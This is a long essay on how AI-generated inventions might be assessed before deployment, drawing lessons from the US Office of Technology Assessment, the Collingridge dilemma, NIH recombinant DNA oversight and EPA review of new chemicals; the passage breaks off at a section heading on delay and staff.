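# Assessing AI-Generated Inventions Before Deployment: Lessons from the History of Technology Assessment

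## What it means to assess an AI-generated invention before deployment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, as a basis for public decisions. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and it operated until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. Several European parliaments also set up such bodies. Regulators, by contrast, examine single products, such as a drug or an industrial chemical, and decide whether a company may sell them.

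The bodies that assess technology developed when people did the inventing. An AI-generated invention is a new product, process, material, organism or program whose essential design came from an AI system. AI systems now produce such designs faster than laboratories can test them. Assessing an invention before deployment means studying it before its first use outside a test setting. Publishing a design also counts as deployment when the design is enough for other people to use the invention.

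### Technology assessment and its forms

The classic description of technology assessment comes from *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, in which the U.S. Congress created an office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. These included physical, biological, economic, social and political effects. Congress also told the office to trace cause and effect where it could, identify other technical means to the same end and compare their impacts, and point out where the evidence was too thin. On this model, an assessment of a new battery must also examine other ways of storing electricity.

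*The Genie in the Bottle*, a commentary written in *Resources* when the Act was new, warned against thinking of assessment only as a way to restrain technology. Assessment could also promote it, because some useful technologies have no private sponsor, since a single producer often cannot keep the gains from an invention for long.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, began doing technology assessments in 2002. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines the subject of an assessment broadly, as an innovation's "primary, secondary, indirect, and delayed" interactions with society, the environment and the economy. For the car, faster travel would be a primary effect, exhaust fumes a secondary one, the growth of suburbs an indirect one, and the buildup of lead from petrol in roadside soil a delayed one.

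Parliamentary technology assessment is technology assessment done by or for a legislature. Analysts supply findings and options, and the elected members decide. EPTA, the European network of bodies that do this work, has 12 full members and 11 associates, one of which is GAO. Some parliaments have a permanent committee, such as Finland's Committee for the Future. Others have a unit inside the parliamentary administration or rely on an independent institute with a mandate to advise them. These bodies tend to study broad subjects. Recent projects that EPTA lists include the potential and risks of AI agents, the spread of antibiotic resistance, and wearable devices in medicine. Each of these fields contains many separate inventions.

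In participatory technology assessment, lay citizens or affected groups help to frame the questions and reach the judgement. Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, bases the case for including them on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas thought that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated, because people revise their goals when they learn what achieving them would require, and they judge technical means partly by their values. He therefore rejected both the view that politicians choose the goals and scientists merely supply the means, and the view that scientific reasoning settles everything and leaves politicians nothing to decide. If he was right, experts cannot finish an assessment alone, and Hennen concludes that some form of public participation is inherent in the idea of technology assessment.

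### Three questions about one invention

Suppose an AI system proposes a new battery compound. A laboratory makes a few grams, builds a coin-sized cell, and finds that the invention works. The cell stores 30 per cent more energy than the best cell on sale and survives a thousand charges.

It is not yet known whether the compound is safe in its intended use. The coin cell test did not show what gas a crushed car battery might release, how the powder might affect the lungs of the workers who press it, or what might leak from a landfill. Toxicologists and fire engineers have to answer those questions with their own experiments, and a compound with very high capacity can fail all of them.

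Suppose that it passes. Each battery is safe, but nobody yet knows what effects a hundred million of them will have. The compound may need a metal that only two countries mine. Cheap storage may let richer households leave the electricity grid, leaving the remaining customers to pay for its upkeep. It may also let armed drones fly longer. Tests on a single cell can't reveal these effects, because they depend on how many batteries are in use and what people do with them.

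An invention's harms can depend on how widely it is used and how people behave with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article by Parson from the mid-2010s, describes chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that were already in wide use when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys stratospheric ozone. One leaking refrigerator does no measurable damage to the ozone layer. The danger smartphones pose on the road depends on what drivers do with them, so inspecting only the handset would miss it. Behaviour can also offset part of an improvement. When cars use less fuel per mile, people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the saving.

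### Advice and permission

A body that assesses an invention may lack the power to stop it, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. Under the 1972 Act, Congress was to use the office's information as "one factor" in considering legislation. The Act also barred the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's results to learn whether a technology worked. GAO's assessments are also advisory. They may set out policy options, which according to the GAO handbook "do not endorse a particular course of action". These options can include promoting a technology as well as regulating its effects.

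Pre-market review is a regulator's check of a single product before anyone may sell or use it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new industrial chemicals this way under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals* describes the programme as a "gatekeeper" that can impose conditions, up to a ban on production. EPA must make an affirmative finding on a chemical's safety before it can go to market.

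EPA's power here is real but narrow. A manufacturer must notify the agency at least 90 days before production starts. EPA asks for all available data on the chemical's structure, production method and volume, by-products, intended use, environmental releases, disposal and human exposure. It does not ask about mines, electricity bills or drones. The law also requires the agency to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. EPA could therefore block the battery compound for poisoning workers, but this procedure gives it no evident ground for blocking the compound because of how cheap storage would affect the grid.

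So the power to refuse an invention belongs to a body that looks mainly at safety, not to the one that studies the invention's wider effects. A legislature can close this gap by acting on the advice it gets, with a tax, a subsidy or a new law, but it seldom does so in a way that an observer could trace. Hennen, who works at a technology assessment institute and is defending the practice, concedes that participatory procedures usually have minimal direct influence on political decisions, and that independent expert advice does little better. Most findings become background knowledge for individual members of parliament, which may still matter a good deal but is much harder to observe than a ban.

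### From proposal to use

An invention can meet resistance at several points on its way into use, and how many depends heavily on the kind of invention.

| Stage | A new battery material | A new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A formula in a file. The developer or a funder can drop it. | Code in a file. The developer or a funder can drop it. |
| Test | A few grams in a laboratory. The laboratory or funder can end the work, and a government can suspend a line of research. | A run on the developer's own computer, perhaps on the same day. Few outsiders will know of it. |
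| Production | Tonnes from a factory. The regulator can refuse or set conditions before manufacture begins. | No separate stage, because copies cost almost nothing. |
| Use | Sale inside products. Authorities can restrict further sales, but a recall is slow and costly. | Begins on publication. A website can take the file down, but the copies remain. |

For the battery compound, the strongest check comes between testing and production. Federal rules provide exemptions for research and test marketing, so the full review normally starts when a company wants to manufacture for general sale. By then the company has something to show the regulator, and very few people outside the laboratory have touched the material. The need for a factory also helps, because a factory takes money, permits and months to build, and it stays in one place where an inspector can find it.

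An algorithm does not need to be manufactured, so posting working code deploys it, whether or not the author intended a product launch. Anyone with a suitable computer can use it within minutes. The last dependable chance to stop it is before publication, when usually only the author, an employer and perhaps a journal know that it exists. A company that keeps the code on its own servers and sells access can still switch the service off later. Many designs fall in between. For example, a well-equipped chemist can make use of a published molecular structure, but almost no one else can.

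This difference matters more if AI speeds up some fields more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that can progress mostly through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where researchers must wait for slow experiments, as in drug development. If they are right, much of the growth will be in algorithms and other designs that people can use directly from a written description, which are the inventions that offer the fewest opportunities to stop them.

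### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard argument against waiting to see what an invention does before regulating it comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold together. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his description of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

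Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a designer or a government could easily have altered the car in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the smog, the leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Today everyone knows the problems, but the car is very hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it and would have to change too, and because firms and workers who depend on it resist. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that Collingridge associated with the most inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure.

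Collingridge had little faith in prediction, but he did not think control was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technical options open. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. Croy thinks prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not foresee everything about the electric car, but they could foresee far more about it than people in 1908 could about the petrol car.

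The record since 1980 mostly supports Croy on this. Parson argues that regulators have often handled novel technologies well when the harm came from a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant from a chimney: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." They have had much more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms, such as ozone depletion, and with harms that depend on how people behave. By that reasoning, an assessor could say a fair amount in advance about fire and toxicity in the battery compound, rather less about the grid, and almost nothing about a mechanism not yet discovered.

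Faster adoption makes the dilemma worse when knowledge of a product's effects depends on how much time has passed. Suppose a harm becomes visible only ten years after first use. By then, a product that spreads evenly over thirty years will have reached a third of its eventual stock, while one that spreads in five years will be fully in place, along with the factories, jobs and habits that come with it.

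*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) turns this intuition into a mathematical model. Society learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, since some side effects appear only after enough time, however widely the technology is used. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale the technology in each period and can never scale it back. The firm's interests differ from society's because it may not bear all the harm or may collect an outsized share of the gains. The paper proves that society gets the best guaranteed result, across the range of what the firm might privately know or want, when a regulator caps the scale reached in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping and gives people time to develop remedies. The assumption that nobody can ever scale back is stronger than Collingridge's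 claim that change becomes costly, and it fits published code quite well but batteries less well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They point out that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. With a tenfold acceleration, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is a bold forecast, but the argument needs much less than a tenfold change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that these human and institutional processes may not speed up along with AI.

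The effect may be smaller than this. Faster invention shortens the period when a technology is easy to change only if deployment also speeds up, and construction and sales may still limit how quickly anything that needs a factory is deployed. AI may also help assessors foresee harms sooner. It may supply more alternatives to a technology that turns out badly, which is close to what Collingridge wanted. The problem is likely to be worst for inventions that spread by copying and whose harms take years to show.

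*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: keep regulation flexible enough to change as knowledge grows, or try to predict a technology's possible futures as early as possible. Congress chose early prediction in 1972, eight years before Collingridge's book appeared.

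## The US Office of Technology Assessment at work, 1972 to 1995

### Why Congress wanted its own analysts

In the early 1960s, most of the federal government's scientific advisers worked for the president. When an executive agency asked Congress to fund a new technology, the committee heard mainly from that agency's experts. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Later that year he warned a House subcommittee that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. In the House debate of 1972, Representative Chuck Mosher described members as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) collects these speeches, which focus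 more on independence from the executive branch than on foresight.

Some members doubted that Congress needed a new agency. They thought GAO or the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions, could do the work for less. Representative Emilio Daddario, who led the effort, first proposed only a board, much like a congressional committee. A later version of the bill proposed an agency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Technology Assessment*, a 1994 paper by Peter Blair, then an assistant director of the office. Congress also created its own budget office and enlarged its other research agencies around this time. Blair reports that many people saw all these steps as a response to President Nixon's claims to power.

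The office's founders were thinking mainly of large programmes for which the government sought money or legislation. Mosher told the House that many, perhaps most, proposals for new technologies reached Congress from the executive branch. The founders therefore did not design the office to keep up with the products that private companies bring to market.

### Who could order a study

The 1972 Act placed the office under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's seats split evenly between the two parties. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years, and the director sat on the board without a vote. The board also chose ten outside members for an advisory council, who served alongside the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

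A committee chair could request a study on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Companies, citizens and ordinary members of Congress could not request one. In practice, the chair and the senior minority member usually made the request together.

These rules gave the office some protection against the charge of serving one party, but they tied it closely to committee leaders. In the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair recalls that rank-and-file members had little stake in the office, which he counts among the reasons Congress closed it.

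The rules also limited how far ahead the office could look. Russell Peterson, its second director, drew up a list of priorities so that the staff could study emerging issues before any committee asked. Many board members chaired committees, and they decided the list would take staff time from their own requests. Blair thinks Peterson overreached. The next director, John Gibbons, settled for a compromise in which the advisory council helped the staff anticipate what Congress would want. The Act called for "early indications" of a technology's effects, but the people who controlled the agenda mostly wanted help with issues already in front of them.

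### One assessment, from request to report

The office's 1988 study of the human genome shows how an assessment worked. Its project director, the physician Robert Cook-Deegan, later wrote a detailed history of the events around it. This makes the steps unusually easy to follow, though the account is a participant's.

In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of genetic research, and the Department of Energy, which studied how radiation damages DNA, were moving towards large programmes to map human DNA. The programmes might also read all of it, some three billion chemical letters. Many biologists feared that such a large reading effort would drain money and talent from small laboratories. Cook-Deegan (1991) recounts in *The Human Genome Project* that he wrote to the office's managers in mid-July to urge a study, because the questions were highly technical and the two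 agencies were heading for conflict. A short discussion with the science adviser to John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then led Dingell to request one.

So the staff helped bring about the request that they then answered. This was normal. A chart of the assessment process in *The OTA Legacy*, an archive that the Office of Technology Assessment compiled as it closed, shows conversations with committee members and their staff before the formal request.

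The office then had to decide whether it had the staff for the job, whether it could add anything useful, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director sent a proposal to the board, which approved the genome study on 30 September 1986. Three more committees, one in the House and two in the Senate, added questions. According to the finished report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Mapping Our Genes* (1988), Congress wanted to know how to judge the reasons for genome projects, fund them and coordinate the agencies. It also asked how to balance scientific cooperation with other countries against commercial competition with them.

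For each major study, the office appointed an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist, chaired the panel for the genome report. Its 16 members included molecular biologists, a research director at the chemical company Du Pont, a management consultant, a professor of health law, a historian of biology and the president of a foundation for hereditary disease. Panels usually met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticised drafts, according to *The Assessment Process*, an account of the procedure preserved by Princeton University. The office did not try to make panel members agree. The genome report carries a notice that the panel does not necessarily endorse it.

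The office's staff controlled its studies, whereas at the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory bodies, a committee of outside experts controls the study and the staff answer to it. Drawing on their years as managers at the office, Banta and Behney (2009) concede in *Office of Technology Assessment health program* that the difference seldom mattered, but think that staff control occasionally produced a stronger report because the people in charge understood Congress.

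The genome staff consisted of a project director, two analysts, a research assistant and a summer intern, with some clerical help. Early in 1987, Cook-Deegan spent two months travelling to interview scientists. One analyst wrote an introduction to the laboratory methods, and the research assistant gathered information on databases and foreign plans. Outside contractors wrote papers on ethics, on the programmes in Europe and Japan, and on comparable episodes in the history of physics. One firm counted scientific papers on gene mapping and found that the yearly number had more than quadrupled in about a decade, according to *U.S. Dominates Publishing of Genome Mapping Articles* in The Scientist.

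The office also held four panel meetings and workshops, each of which drew more than a hundred people. Participants at one workshop estimated that the main projects would cost $45 million to $50 million a year at first, rising to $200 million to $250 million over five years. The staff then wrote a draft, sent it to roughly 200 people for criticism, and revised it. The board reviewed every major study before release.

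The report came out in April 1988, about 19 months after the board had approved the study. Its most useful contribution may have been to break up a question that the public argument had treated as a single decision for or against a crash programme. The staff described many genome projects at different stages, and said that most of the dispute concerned only one of them, reading every human chromosome. Almost nobody objected to better databases and instruments. The staff expected that only pilot projects could settle whether a concerted effort on the disputed project made sense.

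The report then set out options for Congress on how much money to give the agencies and how to share data and materials, organise the work and pass results to industry. It did not say which agency should lead, but readers could detect a preference. A notice of the report's release, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009 as *Mapping Our Genes. Genome Project*, said that a task force drawn from several agencies "would be the best way" to coordinate the research.

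### What Congress did with the genome report

Members used the report mainly in two hearings, in April and June 1988. Senator Pete Domenici had earlier proposed putting the energy secretary in charge of mapping the genome. When that plan met resistance, Senator Lawton Chiles introduced a bill to create an interagency task force instead. The Senate passed it by 88 votes to 1. NIH and the Department of Energy could either cooperate visibly or risk a law that neither liked. After reaching a tacit agreement with the staff of two House committees, they signed a memorandum of understanding, hoping to prevent a House vote.

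Congress therefore got coordination without completing legislation. The report had helped members press for that coordination, though how much is hard to say. Both agencies already had money for genome research in their budgets for fiscal 1988, which began six months before the report appeared. Cook-Deegan calls those budget lines the pivotal event. He also thinks two separate programmes became all but inevitable once the Department of Energy had won its first funding from Congress. The report came too late to influence whether the programmes would exist, though it could still influence how they would work together.

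The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published its own genome report at about the same time. It had approved the study in the same hour that the board approved the office's. Its committee of eminent scientists laid out a research plan that most of the field came to accept, which the office's staff had neither the standing nor the expertise to do. The committee was much weaker on how the government should organize the project. The office's staff had spent months studying which agency should lead, but Cook-Deegan writes that the committee had not collected enough information to judge. It advised Congress to choose a lead agency without naming one.

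### Output, money and staff

The office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. The health programme, one of nine in the early 1990s, completed about 80 full assessments in 21 years, or roughly four a year.

Congress gave the office $2 million in fiscal 1974 and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Adjusted for inflation, the budget peaked in 1992. Appropriations laws capped the permanent staff at 130 people in fiscal 1978 and at 143 from 1985. Official staff counts for the early 1990s are about 200, possibly because they began to include contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service. The office hired about 40 per cent of its researchers temporarily, for particular studies.

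The office depended heavily on outsiders, though counts of them differ widely. The office itself reported nearly 5,000 panellists and workshop participants a year. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who chaired its board at the end, put the number at several hundred in an ordinary year and up to 1,500 in some years.

Review capacity, the number of assessments of a given depth that a body can finish in a year, matters most for a comparison with other methods. *In Memoriam*, a speech Houghton gave on the eve of the office's closure (Houghton, 1995), reports about 20 new projects a year, with 30 to 60 in progress. These numbers are consistent, since 20 starts a year would keep about 40 projects under way if each took two years. In *OTA's Gibbons*, a profile of the director, Mervis counted more than two dozen major reports a year, along with hundreds of briefings.

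The office worked much faster in fiscal 1995, when its staff delivered 61 reports and background papers as closure approached. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), they dropped some projects, cut the depth or scope of others, issued partial results and worked many extra hours. That output shows how fast the staff could finish work that was already well advanced, but it is little evidence of a pace they could have sustained.

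### Evidence that the office influenced decisions

The office's supporters made the largest claims for it. Houghton linked it to debates on the Energy Security Act of 1980, the Clean Air Act, foreign aid and the Superfund law on toxic waste sites. He added that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation, and that work on farm policy had led to important changes in the Department of Agriculture. Senator Edward Kennedy, one of the office's founders, wrote that it had saved the government money "many times over", but he gave no figures. Both men were defending an agency they had just failed to save. Houghton also worded his claims carefully, mostly crediting the office with taking part in debates, which is easier to establish than changing their outcome.

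Blair gives more concrete examples of this influence. While Congress was debating the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties asked the office's analysts to estimate how particular provisions would affect particular states. Members also wanted to know whether the power system would break down if they opened it to competition. The office concluded that careful deregulation was technically workable. The electricity industry did later become more competitive, but Blair's account cannot show that its monopolies would have remained without the study.

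The office's influence on legislation is easiest to trace in its health programme. Until the late 1970s Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for the elderly, did not pay for preventive care. In 1979 the office published an analysis that found a vaccine against pneumococcal disease to be good value for money. Merck Sharp and Dohme, one of the manufacturers, bound the report in a special cover and took it to every congressional office, and Congress amended the law to cover the vaccine. At least one observer protested that Medicare still excluded the influenza vaccine, which was more important. The office analysed that vaccine too and found it highly cost-effective, and Congress eventually extended Medicare to cover it.

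Banta and Behney report that further studies of preventive services followed, and that Medicare came to cover the services the office found cost-effective but not those that failed the test, such as cholesterol screening. This is better evidence than a list of laws, because Medicare's decisions matched the findings both when it covered a service and when it did not. But Banta and Behney ran the programme they describe, and the first success was partly due to a company with a product to sell.

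They also describe studies that changed little. A 1990 report on a better way for Medicare to make such decisions had no visible effect. During an early and much-admired study of whether medical technologies were safe and effective, the staff and the panel became so absorbed in the evidence that they almost forgot to ask how anyone would use it. They noticed the gap at the panel's last meeting and added a short discussion. *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, in The Scientist, likewise says that a report occasionally had a clear effect on a decision, but that the effects were more often subtle and indirect.

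### The staff's own review in 1993

The most thorough study of the office's work was internal. In 1992 Gibbons asked five staff members to examine the policy analysis in the office's full reports. They read 18 reports, two from each programme, and four former congressional staff members separately judged a set of 12. The team also telephoned current congressional staff, collected essays from five former project directors, interviewed a dozen new ones, and held a workshop with ten outside experts. The office published the results for its staff as *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993).

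Nearly everyone the team consulted thought the office was the best, or close to the best, at analyzing technology policy. The team's own view, after reading the 18 reports, was more mixed.

| What the team found | Reports, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Very good or excellent ease of reading | 10 |
| No index | 8 |
| Major or minor lapses of objectivity | 7 |
| Explicit or implicit recommendations | 7 |
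| Recommendations with solid support | 3 |
| Little or no analysis of the options presented | about 8 |

The number of recommendations surprised the reviewers. Blair remembers that the office made recommendations in its first assessment, recognised the mistake and never did so again. Many of the staff believed that the 1972 Act forbade recommendations, but the reviewers found no such ban in the Act and no written policy against them. Offering options and leaving the choice to Congress was a custom that project directors applied unevenly.

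The weak analysis of options matters more for the office's usefulness. A legislator choosing between options needs to know what each would cost, whether it would work and what else it might cause. In almost half of the reports, the staff had barely examined those questions. Project directors admitted that they had spent more effort on describing problems than on comparing solutions. About half of them had developed options by "brainstorming" with their staff, and about half by "sitting and thinking". The reviewers singled out the genome report for its analysis of options, so it shows the method at its best and is not typical.

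Congressional staff also complained about delay. A full report took 24 months on average, the length of one Congress. The reviewers knew of several cases in which a report had clearly influenced a law passed about five years later. A few good reports had also come out quickly, including one on exploring the Moon and Mars and another on car fuel economy. Both had experienced project directors who already knew something about the subject.

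The reviewers classed 13 of the reports as responses to an existing problem and five as studies of what a new technology might bring. They rated the policy analysis higher in the first group. They gave the difference little weight because only five reports were about new technologies, but they suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to understand than future ones. That suggestion fits Collingridge's argument that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new.

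Programme managers chose the 18 reports for the review and had little reason to pick their worst, and the reviewers were judging colleagues. However, the reviewers wrote for internal use and reported a good deal that was unflattering, which makes their criticisms more believable than the tributes of 1995. They judged how well the staff had analysed policy, but did not measure how far the reports had changed laws or check whether predictions had come true.

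No known study has compared the office's forecasts as a body with what happened, so its accuracy remains largely a matter of reputation. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Houghton claimed that the office's studies in the late 1980s had made clear that centrally planned economies could not survive, but he said this after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The genome report stated that genome projects raised no new questions of patent law, but disputes over gene patents soon followed. In notes for the DNA Patent Database, Cook-Deegan later admitted that he had written the sentence and called it a "misleading oversimplification" of a more careful chapter deeper in the report.

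### Value judgements and lay opinion

Some critics thought the office had deeper faults than slow or uneven work. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), Richard Sclove, who founded the Loka Institute to promote public involvement in science policy, argued that the office presented its work as objective even though its analysts could not avoid making value judgements. He also argued that it dealt unevenly with ethical and social effects, and that it consulted experts and organised interests but gave ordinary citizens little part in its assessments.

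Blair, a former staff member, recalls that the office made it a high priority to stay out of the part of a debate that concerned values. It described the probable effects of each option and left members of Congress to decide which they preferred. This division of labour made democratic sense, since voters had elected the members and not the analysts. It also helped a small agency work for both parties at once.

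But the 1993 reviewers had already conceded much of Sclove's point. They called absolute objectivity "virtually impossible", and one participant in their workshop observed that analysts make a value choice whenever they pick a method, a set of data or a list of options. The reviewers found that one report discussed how to carry out a policy without explaining why it was worthwhile, and that few of the 18 reports included an option for the federal government to do less. They wanted their colleagues to notice such choices and state them openly, rather than try harder to be neutral. Sclove later asked for something close to this.

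The office maintained that its panels, workshops and reviews helped it see where trained and lay people differed. Houghton cited a study of offshore energy, begun in 1975, that involved nearly 15,000 people, and a later evaluation that involved about 800 African farmers and herders. The office could therefore reach well beyond experts when it chose to, but Houghton did not explain what the 15,000 people did, and they may only have answered a questionnaire rather than helped to reach a judgement. Lay people ordinarily had a much smaller role. All 16 members of the genome panel held professional posts in science, medicine, law, business, philanthropy or scholarship, although the panel's questions included how society should handle knowledge about everyone's genes.

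## Regulators that review products one by one, from 1974

The Office of Technology Assessment started about 20 projects a year and could decline the rest, but a regulator with a legal duty to check every new product can't decline any. It has to spend very little effort on most products so that it has time for the few that may be dangerous. US agencies have tried to do this for genetically altered organisms since the 1970s, and for industrial chemicals and medical devices under laws that Congress passed in 1976.

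### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the combined, or recombinant, molecule. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers largely respected it. Berg's group also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee, which it did that autumn.

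In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They had almost no data on the risks, so they agreed to match the precautions to their best guess about the danger. Experiments that looked harmless needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed more secure rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few had to wait.

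NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a short list of banned experiments, which included any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. Researchers who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, but companies paying for their own research did not.

The rules soon looked too strict. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of the experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH did not revise the guidelines until the end of 1978. That revision exempted several classes of experiment, and later revisions exempted most laboratory work.

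NIH also moved much of the remaining work to biosafety committees at the researchers' own institutions, which let the national advisory committee concentrate on unusual cases. Tulane University's *Recombinant DNA Categories* sets out the six resulting categories. The strictest included experiments that might make a disease-causing microbe resistant to a drug doctors use against it. These needed approval from the local committee and the NIH director, as well as review by the national committee. The sixth category is exempt even from local oversight.

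The feared epidemics never came, perhaps because the precautions worked or because there was little danger to begin with; nobody can now tell which. But experience with bacteria inside laboratories was a poor guide to what they would do in a field. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. A federal court stopped the experiment, and in 1985 an appeals court agreed that NIH had not properly examined the environmental effects.

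Gene transfer into patients began under much closer control. The National Academies date the first approved treatment study, on a child with a severe immune disorder, to 1990. According to NIH (1996), each experiment at the time needed review by two committees and approval from the NIH director. NIH merged the committees in 1992 and a year later let members review plans for single patients in writing between quarterly meetings. Under a 1995 agreement, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already regulated the treatments as medical products, took over reviewing trial plans. The two agencies would jointly choose which plans deserved public discussion.

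In July 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing the advisory committee and leaving all approvals to FDA. NIH kept the committee but gave up its own power to approve trials in 1997. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. NIH also learned that researchers in similar trials had not sent it most of their reports of serious side effects, which reviewers need to protect later patients. A lack of advance review was not the main problem, because the committee had discussed Gelsinger's trial in public before it began.

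By 2014 researchers had registered more than 1,200 gene-transfer trials with NIH. That year the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academies, advised NIH to review only exceptional trials. NIH took the advice and found that very few trials qualified. In 2019 it ended case-by-case review after almost 30 years. It stopped requiring researchers to submit their plans and gave the committee a new role, advising on emerging biotechnologies. NIH argued that its review had come to duplicate the work of FDA and of local ethics and biosafety boards, which still examine individual trials.

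### New industrial chemicals

The law that requires companies to give EPA 90 days' notice of a new chemical does not specify any tests they must run first. EPA's staff therefore often have to predict a chemical's effects with little direct evidence. They look for analogues, which are better-studied chemicals with similar structures, and use models to fill gaps in the data.

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) describes a review in 13 steps. Staff first check that the notice is complete, and chemists check whether the substance is already on the national inventory. Other specialists estimate how long the substance will last in the environment, whether it will build up in living things, and how toxic it may be to fish and people. Engineers estimate how much will escape from the factory and how much workers will be exposed to. Risk assessors then combine the toxicity and exposure estimates,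 for example by comparing the expected concentration in a stream with the concentration that would cause concern. Finally, a case manager works out controls with the company, such as protective equipment, limits on releases into water, or further tests.

Reviewers sometimes save work by treating similar chemicals alike. In 2022 EPA introduced a standard approach for new biofuels, which replaced six risk assessments with one report. Later that year it announced another for mixed metal oxides, including materials for the positive electrodes of electric car batteries, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews*, an audit from 2023. These approaches are a step towards class-level assessment, in which one assessment covers a family of similar inventions, though EPA still decides on each chemical separately. A new battery compound could benefit if it was chemically similar enough to the oxides EPA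 already knew.

Exemptions save more time. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can ask for a low-volume exemption, which EPA is supposed to decide on within 30 days. Exemption requests now make up more than half of all submissions. EPA still assesses the risks, and may require the company to limit how it uses or disposes of the chemical as a condition of the exemption. The exemption covers only the company that requested it. EPA granted about four-fifths of the requests it completed between June 2016 and August 2025.

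#### The 2016 change in the burden of proof

Until 2016 a company could start manufacturing when the 90 days ran out unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made formal decisions on about 20 per cent of submissions and dropped the rest from further review, so those chemicals could go to market. This default let EPA handle a large volume of submissions. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 full notices since 1979. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions on a chemical's manufacture or use, and companies facing action withdrew 2,082 notices.

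The same figures show that a lot of effort can go into reviewing products that nobody makes. A company has to tell EPA when it starts producing a chemical that has been through full review. By June 2016 EPA had received 14,206 of these reports, or about 35 for every 100 full notices, so most of the chemicals in those notices had apparently never gone into production.

In 2016 Congress reversed the default by requiring EPA to make a formal decision on the risk of every notified chemical before manufacture can begin. A slow review now keeps the chemical off the market. The review must also cover every intended, known or reasonably foreseeable use. EPA says in *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* that the change increased its workload about fivefold.

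That estimate does not hold because companies began filing fewer notices. They filed about 600 full notices a year between fiscal 2010 and 2015, of which EPA would have decided about 120 at the old rate. Between fiscal 2021 and 2024 they filed about 215 a year, all of which needed a decision. The number of required decisions therefore less than doubled, although each one may take more work than before. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) links the fall in submissions partly to uncertainty about how long reviews would take. The council lobbies for the industry, but its explanation is plausible, since a company has less reason to develop a chemical if it cannot predict when it may sell it.

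#### Delay and staff

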